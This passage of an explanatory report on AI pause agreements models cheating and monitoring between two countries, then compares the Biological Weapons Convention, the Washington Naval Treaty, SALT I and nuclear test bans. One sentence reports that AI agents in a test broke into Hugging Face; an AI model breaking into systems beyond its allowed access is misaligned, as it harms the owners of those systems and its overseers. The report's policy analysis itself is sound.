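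Let *m* be the monitoring level, measured as the average number of times a month that it would detect a continuing secret advance. Let *w* be the response window, the number of months the other country has before the cheat overtakes it. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

*2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−mw)*

This requires *m* × *w* to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

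Monitoring must also be worthwhile for the countries. Each gains 1.5 from cooperation (2.5 minus 1.0), but monitoring at level *m* reduces that gain by 27 × *m*. They will therefore accept a level of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Cooperation can hold only if this level is enough to deter cheating, so the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, so the condition holds at that point. But Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that began cheating later would have more chips and close the same gap sooner.

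| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Can cooperation hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below the required 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden on the countries would outweigh what they gain from the agreement. Neither country's AI has become more capable by then, so someone tracking only the gap between their best models would see no warning.

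In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even if cheating would probably succeed. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unattractive at these payoffs would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared a secret superintelligence project would surely want better odds, and would have to pay more for them.

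### What would make an agreement last longer?

The result changes a lot with the terms of the agreement and the assumptions about the two countries.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| Verified safety research on both sides | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
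| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In the second row, the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from pausing together to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and monitoring is worth more to both countries.

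Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. The game therefore covers only the first 31.8 months, and its end does not mean that cooperation fails.

Nearly equal countries would find an agreement harder to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, already less than the required window of 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring could make an agreement possible between them by shortening the required window to 3.4 months.

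Gan also compares uses for the paused chips when the leader pauses alone for 12 months and the follower races on. If the leader puts its research chips into safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 29%, compared with 80% if both countries race. If it instead gives all its chips to customers and stops safety research too, the chance is 71%, so most of the pause's benefit is lost. This difference depends on a strong assumption, that the danger ends once the first country completes its development. If the second country's programme remains dangerous, the chance is 94% with the safety work and 96% without it.

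### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls 18.9 months a boundary for the stated inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. That figure depends most on the payoffs, which Gan chose. Gan values control over advanced AI at four times what a country places on surviving without it, and says no evidence guides either number. Gan also chose the monitoring cost, which includes money and other resources but not the military risk of letting in a rival's inspectors.

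The follower's starting position comes from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan focuses less on the leader's chance to cheat, and assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that time also shrank as chips accumulated, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive lead, cooperation would last only until month 12.4.

Another assumption is that overtaking a paused rival is itself a decisive victory. In Gan's main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would fall behind but still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

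The basic payoffs also assume milder risks than the rest of Gan's scenario. With those higher risks, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. If the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation is worth less to both sides and can hold for only 0.1 months at the same monitoring cost.

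Gan reports using Anthropic's Claude for the paper's algebra, code and editing. Gan checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. Readers can check the 6.9-month condition with a calculator, but the catch-up times come from the code, so an independent rerun would be useful.

The direction of the result is more credible than the dates. If a country can secretly use a growing stock of chips, its rival will have less time to respond. This is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, reported by Semafor, for a temporary pause by the United States and China. Gan summarises it as a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. That pause would need cheaper monitoring, stronger incentives or slower growth in computing than in Gan's basic example.

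Gan doesn't include income from existing systems, but the same formula can show why it matters. Suppose a treaty also banned the use of existing AI, and this lowered each country's payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.2. The required response window would rise from 6.9 to 13.6 months. The follower could catch up in 12 months, so cooperation couldn't hold even at the start. On these invented payoffs, an agreement is possible only if existing systems stay in use. But if the income from those systems made computing power double every three months instead of six, the agreement would be eight months shorter.

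Governments could try to keep the benefit and avoid most of the drawback by letting existing systems run while limiting new chips. In Gan's model, if computing power stopped growing, the follower would need the same time to catch up whenever it began cheating, so the window would not shrink. That time would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes that the follower's computing power grows while it catches up. Sanders's proposed freeze on data centres would do something like this in one country, though without a limit on training.

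A limit on chips would eventually hurt users, because more people would have to share the same machines. Moving chips from research to serving users would delay this. A company that had used half its computing power for research could give that half to customers and meet a doubling of demand without buying anything. If demand grew at the rate Gan assumes for computing, the added capacity would last six months, and there would be no extra chips for safety research.

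## What did the ban on biological weapons stop, and did it hold?

Gan's two countries won't keep a bargain unless they can monitor each other. In the 1970s, governments made such a bargain with almost no way to do this. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and still has no inspectors, bans weapons that use bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to kill or disable people, animals or crops.

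The Convention often comes up in arguments about restraining AI because most of the world agreed to give up a dangerous technology. It banned finished weapons but let the science continue, whereas an AI pause would do roughly the reverse, stopping the development of more powerful systems while existing ones stay in use.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the first treaty on germ warfare, banned only the use of germ weapons, according to *Biological Weapons*, a page from the United Nations disarmament centre UNRCPD. Countries could still develop and store them. Many also reserved the right to retaliate with them, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to use them first. Japan signed it without ratifying it, and its army spread plague in China during the Second World War.

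The United States had also signed without ratifying, and it started its own programme in 1943. By the late 1960s it had stocks of several agents and had tested their spread over the Pacific. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years when President Richard Nixon ended it.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant to make people ill without killing them, and would limit its research to defence. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he also backed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported. In a longer written statement, Nixon (1969) promised to finally send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

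Nixon explained publicly that germ weapons could have uncontrollable effects and might start global epidemics. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that the United States would never use germs, and that if anyone used them on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em".

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, reconstructed the decision in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Officials doubted that commanders could rely on weapons that take days to work and depend on the wind. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also stood to gain from discrediting germ weapons, which were cheap enough for a poor country to threaten a rich one. And Nixon wanted goodwill while protesters were attacking his use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

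Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records the formal orders, begins by abolishing the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and treating the two programmes separately. This let Nixon give up biological weapons, which the armed forces valued less. The memorandum also allowed research into offensive germ warfare where defence required it, an exception that later caused trouble.

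In February 1970 Nixon added toxins to the ban, and the armed forces destroyed their stocks over the next three years. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, which had been the centre of the programme, became a cancer research laboratory. The United States gave up its weapons without requiring other countries to do the same, and it had destroyed most of them before the treaty came into force.

### What the treaty forbids

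The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. By early 2026 it had 189 parties. Egypt, Israel and Syria were among the eight countries still outside it.

Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins unless their kind and amount are justified for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

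The negotiators banned biological agents and toxins held without a peaceful purpose, rather than listing forbidden organisms or setting a limit in grams. Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject tiny amounts of it to treat muscle spasms. A drug company can hold enough for its patients, but a tonne of the toxin in bomb casings would have no peaceful explanation. In cases between these two, somebody has to judge what the owner intends.

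The ban's 1972 wording covers even a virus that nobody had imagined at the time, as soon as someone makes it for a hostile purpose. A limit on the FLOP used to train an AI model, by contrast, permits stronger models as methods improve. Compliance with a FLOP limit is easier to check, though, because it depends on a number a regulator can calculate rather than on someone's intention.

Article II gave each party nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy any forbidden agents, weapons and equipment it already had, or turn them to peaceful use. American agencies certified that they had complied as of 26 December 1975, the last day allowed.

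*BWC Article X* (2025) explains that the Convention's tenth article obliges the parties to cooperate on peaceful biology and make it as widely accessible as possible. In 1973, the year after the Convention was signed, scientists first moved genes between organisms using the method that became genetic engineering, and the Convention put no limit on how far they could develop it.

### The reverse of an AI pause

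| | Biological Weapons Convention | AI pause with continued use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing stock | Parties destroy it or turn it to peaceful use | People keep using it |
| New production | Banned if it has no peaceful purpose | Banned above a set level, whatever the purpose |
| Research | Free for peaceful purposes, and parties must share its benefits | Stops at the frontier |
| Test for what is forbidden | Purpose and quantity | Capability, or computing as a substitute for it |

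If the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had worked like an AI pause, it would have stopped biologists from developing more powerful microbes but let armed forces keep the biological weapons they already had. Few people would have considered that a success. An AI treaty modelled on the Convention would require governments to delete AI systems built as weapons, but would let companies train more capable models for any peaceful purpose.

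The difference comes partly from what people fear. A germ weapon is dangerous because somebody wants to use it, so it makes sense to base a treaty on purpose. People who fear losing control of AI expect the worst systems to come from companies that want to cure diseases and sell software, and any rule based on purpose would allow their work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, which is about as defensive a purpose as an AI company can have.

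The Convention is closer to the permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would forbid superintelligence and provide for its destruction. That part is stricter than the Convention, though, because it would apply even if a company showed that its superintelligence was for medicine.

The comparison still holds in part, because both kinds of agreement permit an activity that uses the same equipment as the forbidden one. For AI that equipment is chips, and for biological weapons it is mainly fermenters, the steel tanks in which companies grow bacteria to make vaccines, enzymes and animal feed.

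Destroying a stockpile of bacteria has a limited effect because a small sample can regrow it. With unlimited food and space, a gram of bacteria that divides every 30 minutes would become a tonne after 20 doublings (2²⁰ is about a million), or 10 hours. In practice food and space run out, so the size of the fermenters limits production much more than the size of the starting sample does. A country that destroyed every bomb but kept a few vials and a large vaccine factory could resume production fairly quickly, though drying the material, filling weapons and testing them would take much longer.

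An AI pause that allowed continued use would have a similar weakness. A country that broke the pause would start with the best existing models, whereas one that broke the Convention after honestly disarming would have to rebuild its weapons.

Exceptions for protective work are another difficulty that an AI pause would share with the biological weapons ban. A scientist who wants to test a vaccine against an enemy's anthrax needs some of that anthrax, or something like it. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built an unfilled copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and had planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials said the projects were defensive. They may have been right, but another country doing the same work could have made the same claim. An AI pause that exempted safety research would leave inspectors with similar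 cases to judge.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, which was responsible for keeping the treaty's official records along with Britain and the United States, broke the treaty from the start.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, divides the programme into two generations. The first ran from the late 1920s to the early 1970s and used ordinary disease agents. The second began around the time the Soviet Union signed the Convention and aimed to use genetics to develop new weapons. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

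The Soviet programme's factories were built to supply a large-scale war. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. By his account, it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days if the government had ordered full production.

The clearest sign of the programme was an accident in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where people began dying of anthrax in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city. The dispute lasted more than a decade, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

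Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, eventually led a team to the city. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. When they mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April, most of the points fell in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day, so tainted meat would not explain where the cases occurred.

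The researchers estimated that the laboratory released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. The death toll is a minimum, because the KGB had taken hospital records and the team had to rely on interviews, gravestones, doctors' notes and an official list of the dead. Later accounts usually give at least 68 deaths.

American intelligence had suspected a violation for years. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a 1984 finding that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme and had also helped others to use toxins in war. The first charge was right, but the second rested largely on "yellow rain", spots found on leaves in South-East Asia that Meselson and other scientists later identified as bee droppings. Without inspectors, outsiders had no good way to tell the true accusation from the doubtful one.

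The West got its first detailed account of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been breaking the treaty for about 14 years. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that it existed and ordered it to stop. He also told a newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time.

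Russia agreed that September to let British and American experts visit its laboratories. They saw several civilian sites, but the military ones stayed closed and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm that the whole programme stopped.

### Other violations, and who found them

| Country | Status | What it did | How the outside world found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
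| United States | Party since 1975 | Destroyed its weapons, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order | A Senate inquiry in 1975 |
| Soviet Union | Party since 1975 | Greatly expanded its programme | A defector in 1989 and Yeltsin in 1992 |
| South Africa | Party since 1975 | Ran a small secret programme in the 1980s, aimed largely at opponents of apartheid | Investigations and public hearings in the 1990s |
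| Iraq | Signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991 | Filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with germs or toxins | UN inspectors and a defector in 1995 |

The Convention's own procedures didn't uncover any of these programmes. A country that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. No country made a formal complaint to the Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an inquiry.

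Iraq shows how hard a search can be even with inspectors in the country. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq and question anyone, which is far more power than any country would normally accept. Iraq still denied for four years that it had made germ weapons, and described its main factory, Al Hakam, as a producer of animal feed. The inspectors' strongest clue was that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium (food for bacteria), far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germ agents, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, that it had put them into weapons.

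Intelligence has also produced false alarms. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. After the invasion, American investigators found none.

The American government still accuses several countries of not complying with the Convention. The U.S. State Department's annual arms control report (2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the department has found that China, Russia and North Korea failed to meet their commitments. The department also complains that nobody has verified the end of China's old offensive programme, which ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s (The Washington Times, 2025). These are one government's judgements, partly based on secret evidence, and the Convention has no neutral body that could test them.

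### The protocol that failed

The negotiators of 1972 knew that the treaty lacked a way to verify compliance. Britain had thought that nobody could verify such a ban with the technology of the time, and the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever others did. The revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq changed opinions, and in 1995 the parties began to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty.

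By 2001 negotiators had a draft inspection agreement of about 210 pages. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have sent staff to a random selection of them, and investigated when one country accused another of breaking the ban. The plan resembled the system for chemical weapons, which has had its own inspectors since 1997.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no rewording would fix it. American officials argued that a country that cheated could easily hide a small programme from inspectors, while honest countries would expose their biodefence work and their companies' commercial secrets. Other governments had their own objections to parts of the text, but most had been willing to continue. The talks stopped after the American rejection.

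The first American argument had some force. A fermenter that made anthrax last month can make vaccine today, and a crew with disinfectant and a few days' notice can remove most of the evidence. But staff at a Biopreparat factory built to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax would have found it hard to explain its size to regular visitors. Visits under the draft might have missed a hidden laboratory, but they might still have made another programme as large as Biopreparat much riskier to attempt.

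### Where the talks stood in 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention and put verification back on the agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who led that year's conference, says this broke a "21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

By the end of the group's August session in Geneva, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because the remaining text contained the hardest disputes and the agreed parts bind nobody unless the whole report passes. Only five days of negotiation remained, planned for 7 to 11 December. A review conference would then take up the results in 2027.

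Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not bring in inspectors. The delegates were mostly deciding which subjects future discussions of verification should cover. They were closer to creating two permanent mechanisms, one to advise on new science and another to help countries benefit from peaceful uses of biology.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the group works by consensus, so a single country can block the result. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned language about legally binding measures and opposed letting non-parties, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund.

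Some of the hardest arguments over the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) arise because it allows peaceful biological work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over exports. Some governments want easier access to materials and expertise, which Article X seems to promise, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help somebody build a weapon.

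Bencini was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. Meanwhile, the science was advancing faster than the negotiations. The chair opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

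### Why didn't germ weapons spread?

CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons less widespread than many people feared. A simpler explanation is that few armies wanted them. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, calls them easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He overlooks Japan's attacks on China and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States when he adds that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. But his main point fits Nixon's reasoning, and it explains why so many governments could sign a treaty without inspections, since they hardly wanted the weapons they were giving up.

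The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still spent heavily on germs for two decades, so the view that biological weapons had little military use doesn't explain its behaviour. The weapons were also potent. At Sverdlovsk, an accidental release of less than a gram of spores killed at least 66 people, some of them four kilometres away. The American programme was at its most advanced when Nixon ended it. A country with a better alternative could decide that biological weapons were of little military use, but other governments judged differently.

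The best evidence that the norm (the shared belief that decent countries don't have such weapons) made a difference is that the violators all hid what they were doing, even though secrecy was a burden. The Soviet Union had to disguise weapons factories as civilian plants and keep most of its own scientists from knowing the full extent of the programme. It also couldn't threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, so they lost much of their value as a deterrent. After Yeltsin admitted the programme existed, the treaty made it hard for him to defend keeping it.

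This evidence is limited because governments also hide many legal weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union was secretive about nearly everything. Nobody knows how many countries would have built germ weapons without the treaty. Countries that didn't want them would not have built them anyway, so the long list of parties is weak evidence of the norm's effect. The norm probably mattered most for governments that were mildly interested, since they would have had to accept secrecy and the risk of scandal for a weapon of doubtful value.

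A harsher view is that the Convention helped the Soviet Union cheat. The United States shut down its offensive programme and dispersed many of the people who understood such work, which made a rival's programme harder to recognise. The freedom to do peaceful biology gave Biopreparat its cover. Soviet leaders could appear to have disarmed while gaining a lead in weapons their main rival had given up.

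The timing supports this view, since the Soviet expansion began as the treaty was signed. But the Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons for more than 40 years by then and might well have expanded its programme without a treaty. Nixon had also ended the American programme before the treaty existed, so the Convention can't have caused that decision. It did make the decision harder to reverse, and it gave Western governments a reason to relax. The harm turned out to be small, partly because American nuclear weapons would have deterred a germ attack anyway.

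Mistrust also encouraged the cheating. In *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek writes that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and assumed the Americans were still making germ weapons in secret. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or used for other work. American officials could have arranged such a tour in the 1970s, but the treaty didn't require them to offer one or give Soviet scientists the right to ask for one.

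## Which treaties stopped new production and left existing equipment in use?

Less than seven weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, Nixon signed a different kind of agreement in Moscow, which stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building more launchers for long-range nuclear missiles but let both keep the ones they had. An AI pause with continued use would work the same way. Governments have also tried this approach with battleships, nuclear tests and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

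| Agreement | What stopped | What stayed in use | How others could check | Where effort moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | New battleships, for ten years | Most modern battleships | Official notices and foreign observers | Cruisers, aircraft carriers and rebuilt battleships |
| US–Soviet interim agreement, 1972 | New missile launchers | Existing launchers and missiles | Satellites | More warheads on each missile |
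| Nuclear test bans, 1963 and 1996 | Nuclear explosions, first above ground and later everywhere | Nuclear arsenals | Earthquake sensors and air samples | Underground tests, then computer models |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making ozone-destroying chemicals | Refrigerators and air conditioners | National reports and air measurements | Substitute chemicals |

### The battleship holiday

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger and more expensive battleships. They met France and Italy in Washington on 12 November 1921, and all five signed a treaty the following February. It dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. According to a copy of the treaty at the National Library of New Zealand, none of the five could start building a new capital ship until ten years after the conference opened,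 with a few exceptions.

The treaty also got rid of some ships. Article II, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), names the capital ships each country could keep. The three largest navies had to dispose of all their others, including those still under construction. The United States could finish two ships of the West Virginia class if it then disposed of two older ones. Britain, which had fewer modern ships, could build two new ones. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, gives the final allowances as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

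Japan accepted three fifths of the American tonnage partly because it couldn't afford a naval arms race. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led its delegation, also saw that a smaller American fleet would threaten Japan less in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when work on it began, and how large it would be. A battleship would have been hard to build in secret, because it took years and thousands of workers. Lying about a ship's weight was much easier, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed. In 1936 the damaged Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar, where British staff found she was well over the limit.

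Most of the competition moved to cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty defined a new capital ship as one of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, and it didn't limit the number of smaller warships. Navies therefore built cruisers up to those limits. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, explains that Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire but couldn't afford that many of the new size. British negotiators tried to lower the limits in Geneva in 1927, where the talks failed, and again in London in 1930.

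The London treaty capped the number of cruisers with eight-inch guns. Japan then designed the Mogami class, large cruisers with 15 six-inch guns each. After it left the treaty system, it replaced the six-inch guns on each ship with ten eight-inch guns.

The Washington treaty limited aircraft carriers, but it let the United States and Japan build some carriers from unfinished hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. Two of these, Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. By then carriers were becoming more important than battleships, whose numbers the treaty was mainly meant to limit.

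Navies also improved the battleships they had kept. Naval Gazing reports that they could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship, but only to protect it from aircraft and submarines. Between 1933 and 1935, Japan rebuilt the *Haruna*, a ship from the First World War, with new engines that gave it a speed of about 30 knots, fast enough to escort aircraft carriers. Drafters of an AI pause would have the same difficulty with updates to existing models, since a repair can also make a model more powerful.

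The halt on new capital ships lasted longer than planned. In 1930 the powers agreed not to start building replacements from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, though France and Italy could still build some they were already entitled to. The three largest navies started no new battleships for almost 15 years, apart from the two Britain was permitted.

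Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain began a new battleship the next day, and the United States and Japan had started their own by the end of 1937. Japan's *Yamato* would be almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The holiday had saved all three countries a great deal of money but hadn't settled their rivalry.

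### Counting launchers but not warheads

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube from which a crew fires a missile. The 1972 agreement (*1972 SALT I*, 1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, they could add submarine launchers if they gave up older launchers, and they could modernise their launchers within size limits.

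The freeze was to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty. The US Department of State (1972) told Nixon that it was "limited in scope and time". The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. American leaders could accept this because they had more bombers and warheads and weren't planning any more silos.

Both sides checked compliance by satellite and agreed not to interfere with each other's checks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Satellites can photograph the deep hole and months of construction that a silo requires, but they can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. This was a large part of why the negotiators limited launchers rather than the warheads that would destroy cities.

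Engineers had already developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began to deploy them in 1970 and continued throughout the freeze. The table compares its two main MIRV missiles with the older missiles they replaced. It counts each older missile as one warhead because it could attack only one target.

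| American missile | Launchers | Warheads before MIRVs | Warheads with MIRVs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman III, on land | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon, on submarines | 496 | 496 | about 4,960 |
| Total | 1,046 | 1,046 | about 6,610 |

The United States could therefore attack about six times as many targets with these launchers without building more of them. The Soviet Union began doing the same in the mid-1970s. It eventually put ten warheads on each of its largest missiles, the SS-18, which gave it about 3,080 warheads in 308 silos.

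MIRVs also gave each side more reason to strike first in a crisis. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles for each silo. If both sides' missiles carry ten warheads, one missile can destroy five silos and the 50 warheads inside them. In this respect, MIRVs were more dangerous than the extra launchers that the agreement prevented.

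The negotiators knew about MIRVs but failed to agree on a ban. In 1970 the United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, which Soviet leaders wouldn't accept. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up with American designs. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs a few years earlier.

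Vague wording also caused a dispute. The two sides agreed not to replace light missiles with heavy ones but never agreed on how large a missile had to be to count as heavy. The Soviet Union later put the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, into silos for light missiles. American critics called this cheating, though the Soviet negotiators had never accepted the American definition.

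When the agreement expired in October 1977, both countries said they would keep to it while they negotiated. Their next treaty, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads on each type. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments mostly followed its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986. In 1991 the two countries signed their first treaty that cut their long-range warheads and had inspectors check the cuts.

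The last treaty in this series, New START, expired in February 2026. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that they set no deadline and did not commit to a new treaty.

### Nuclear tests moved underground

In the 1950s and early 1960s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive dust around the world, and some of it ended up in children's milk. Protests about health and the environment led to a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space. But the nuclear powers went on testing underground to develop new weapons, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international group of doctors who campaign against nuclear arms.

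The United States carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty as before it. The treaty did very little to limit weapons development, because designers can learn most of what they need from underground explosions. It worked well as a public health measure, though France and China didn't sign and continued to test in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Underground testing stopped much later. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. In 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. More than 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights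 nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out these later tests, the last in 2017.

The treaty has not come into force. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, but it requires ratification by all 44 countries it names, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The ban still has some legal force, because countries that have signed have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

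No country had to give up a weapon. Since 1994 the United States has maintained its warheads with supercomputer models and laboratory experiments instead of test explosions. Engineers take some warheads apart each year, look for ageing parts and calculate whether any changes would matter. The Pentagon and the Energy Department certify the result annually. Some experts still want to resume underground tests to make sure ageing weapons work.

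The models depend on data from past explosions, so the test ban is easiest to accept for countries that have already tested a lot. It still makes new designs harder. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, argues that the ban impedes the development of more advanced warheads and so helps to prevent dangerous competition.

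But armed forces can make an old warhead more effective without changing its nuclear part. In a 2017 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol described a new fuse on American submarine missiles, which adjusts the height of the explosion to correct for some errors in aim. They estimated that the fuse had roughly tripled the power of the American missile force to destroy protected targets such as silos. The United States could do this without a nuclear test.

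### How small a test can monitors detect?

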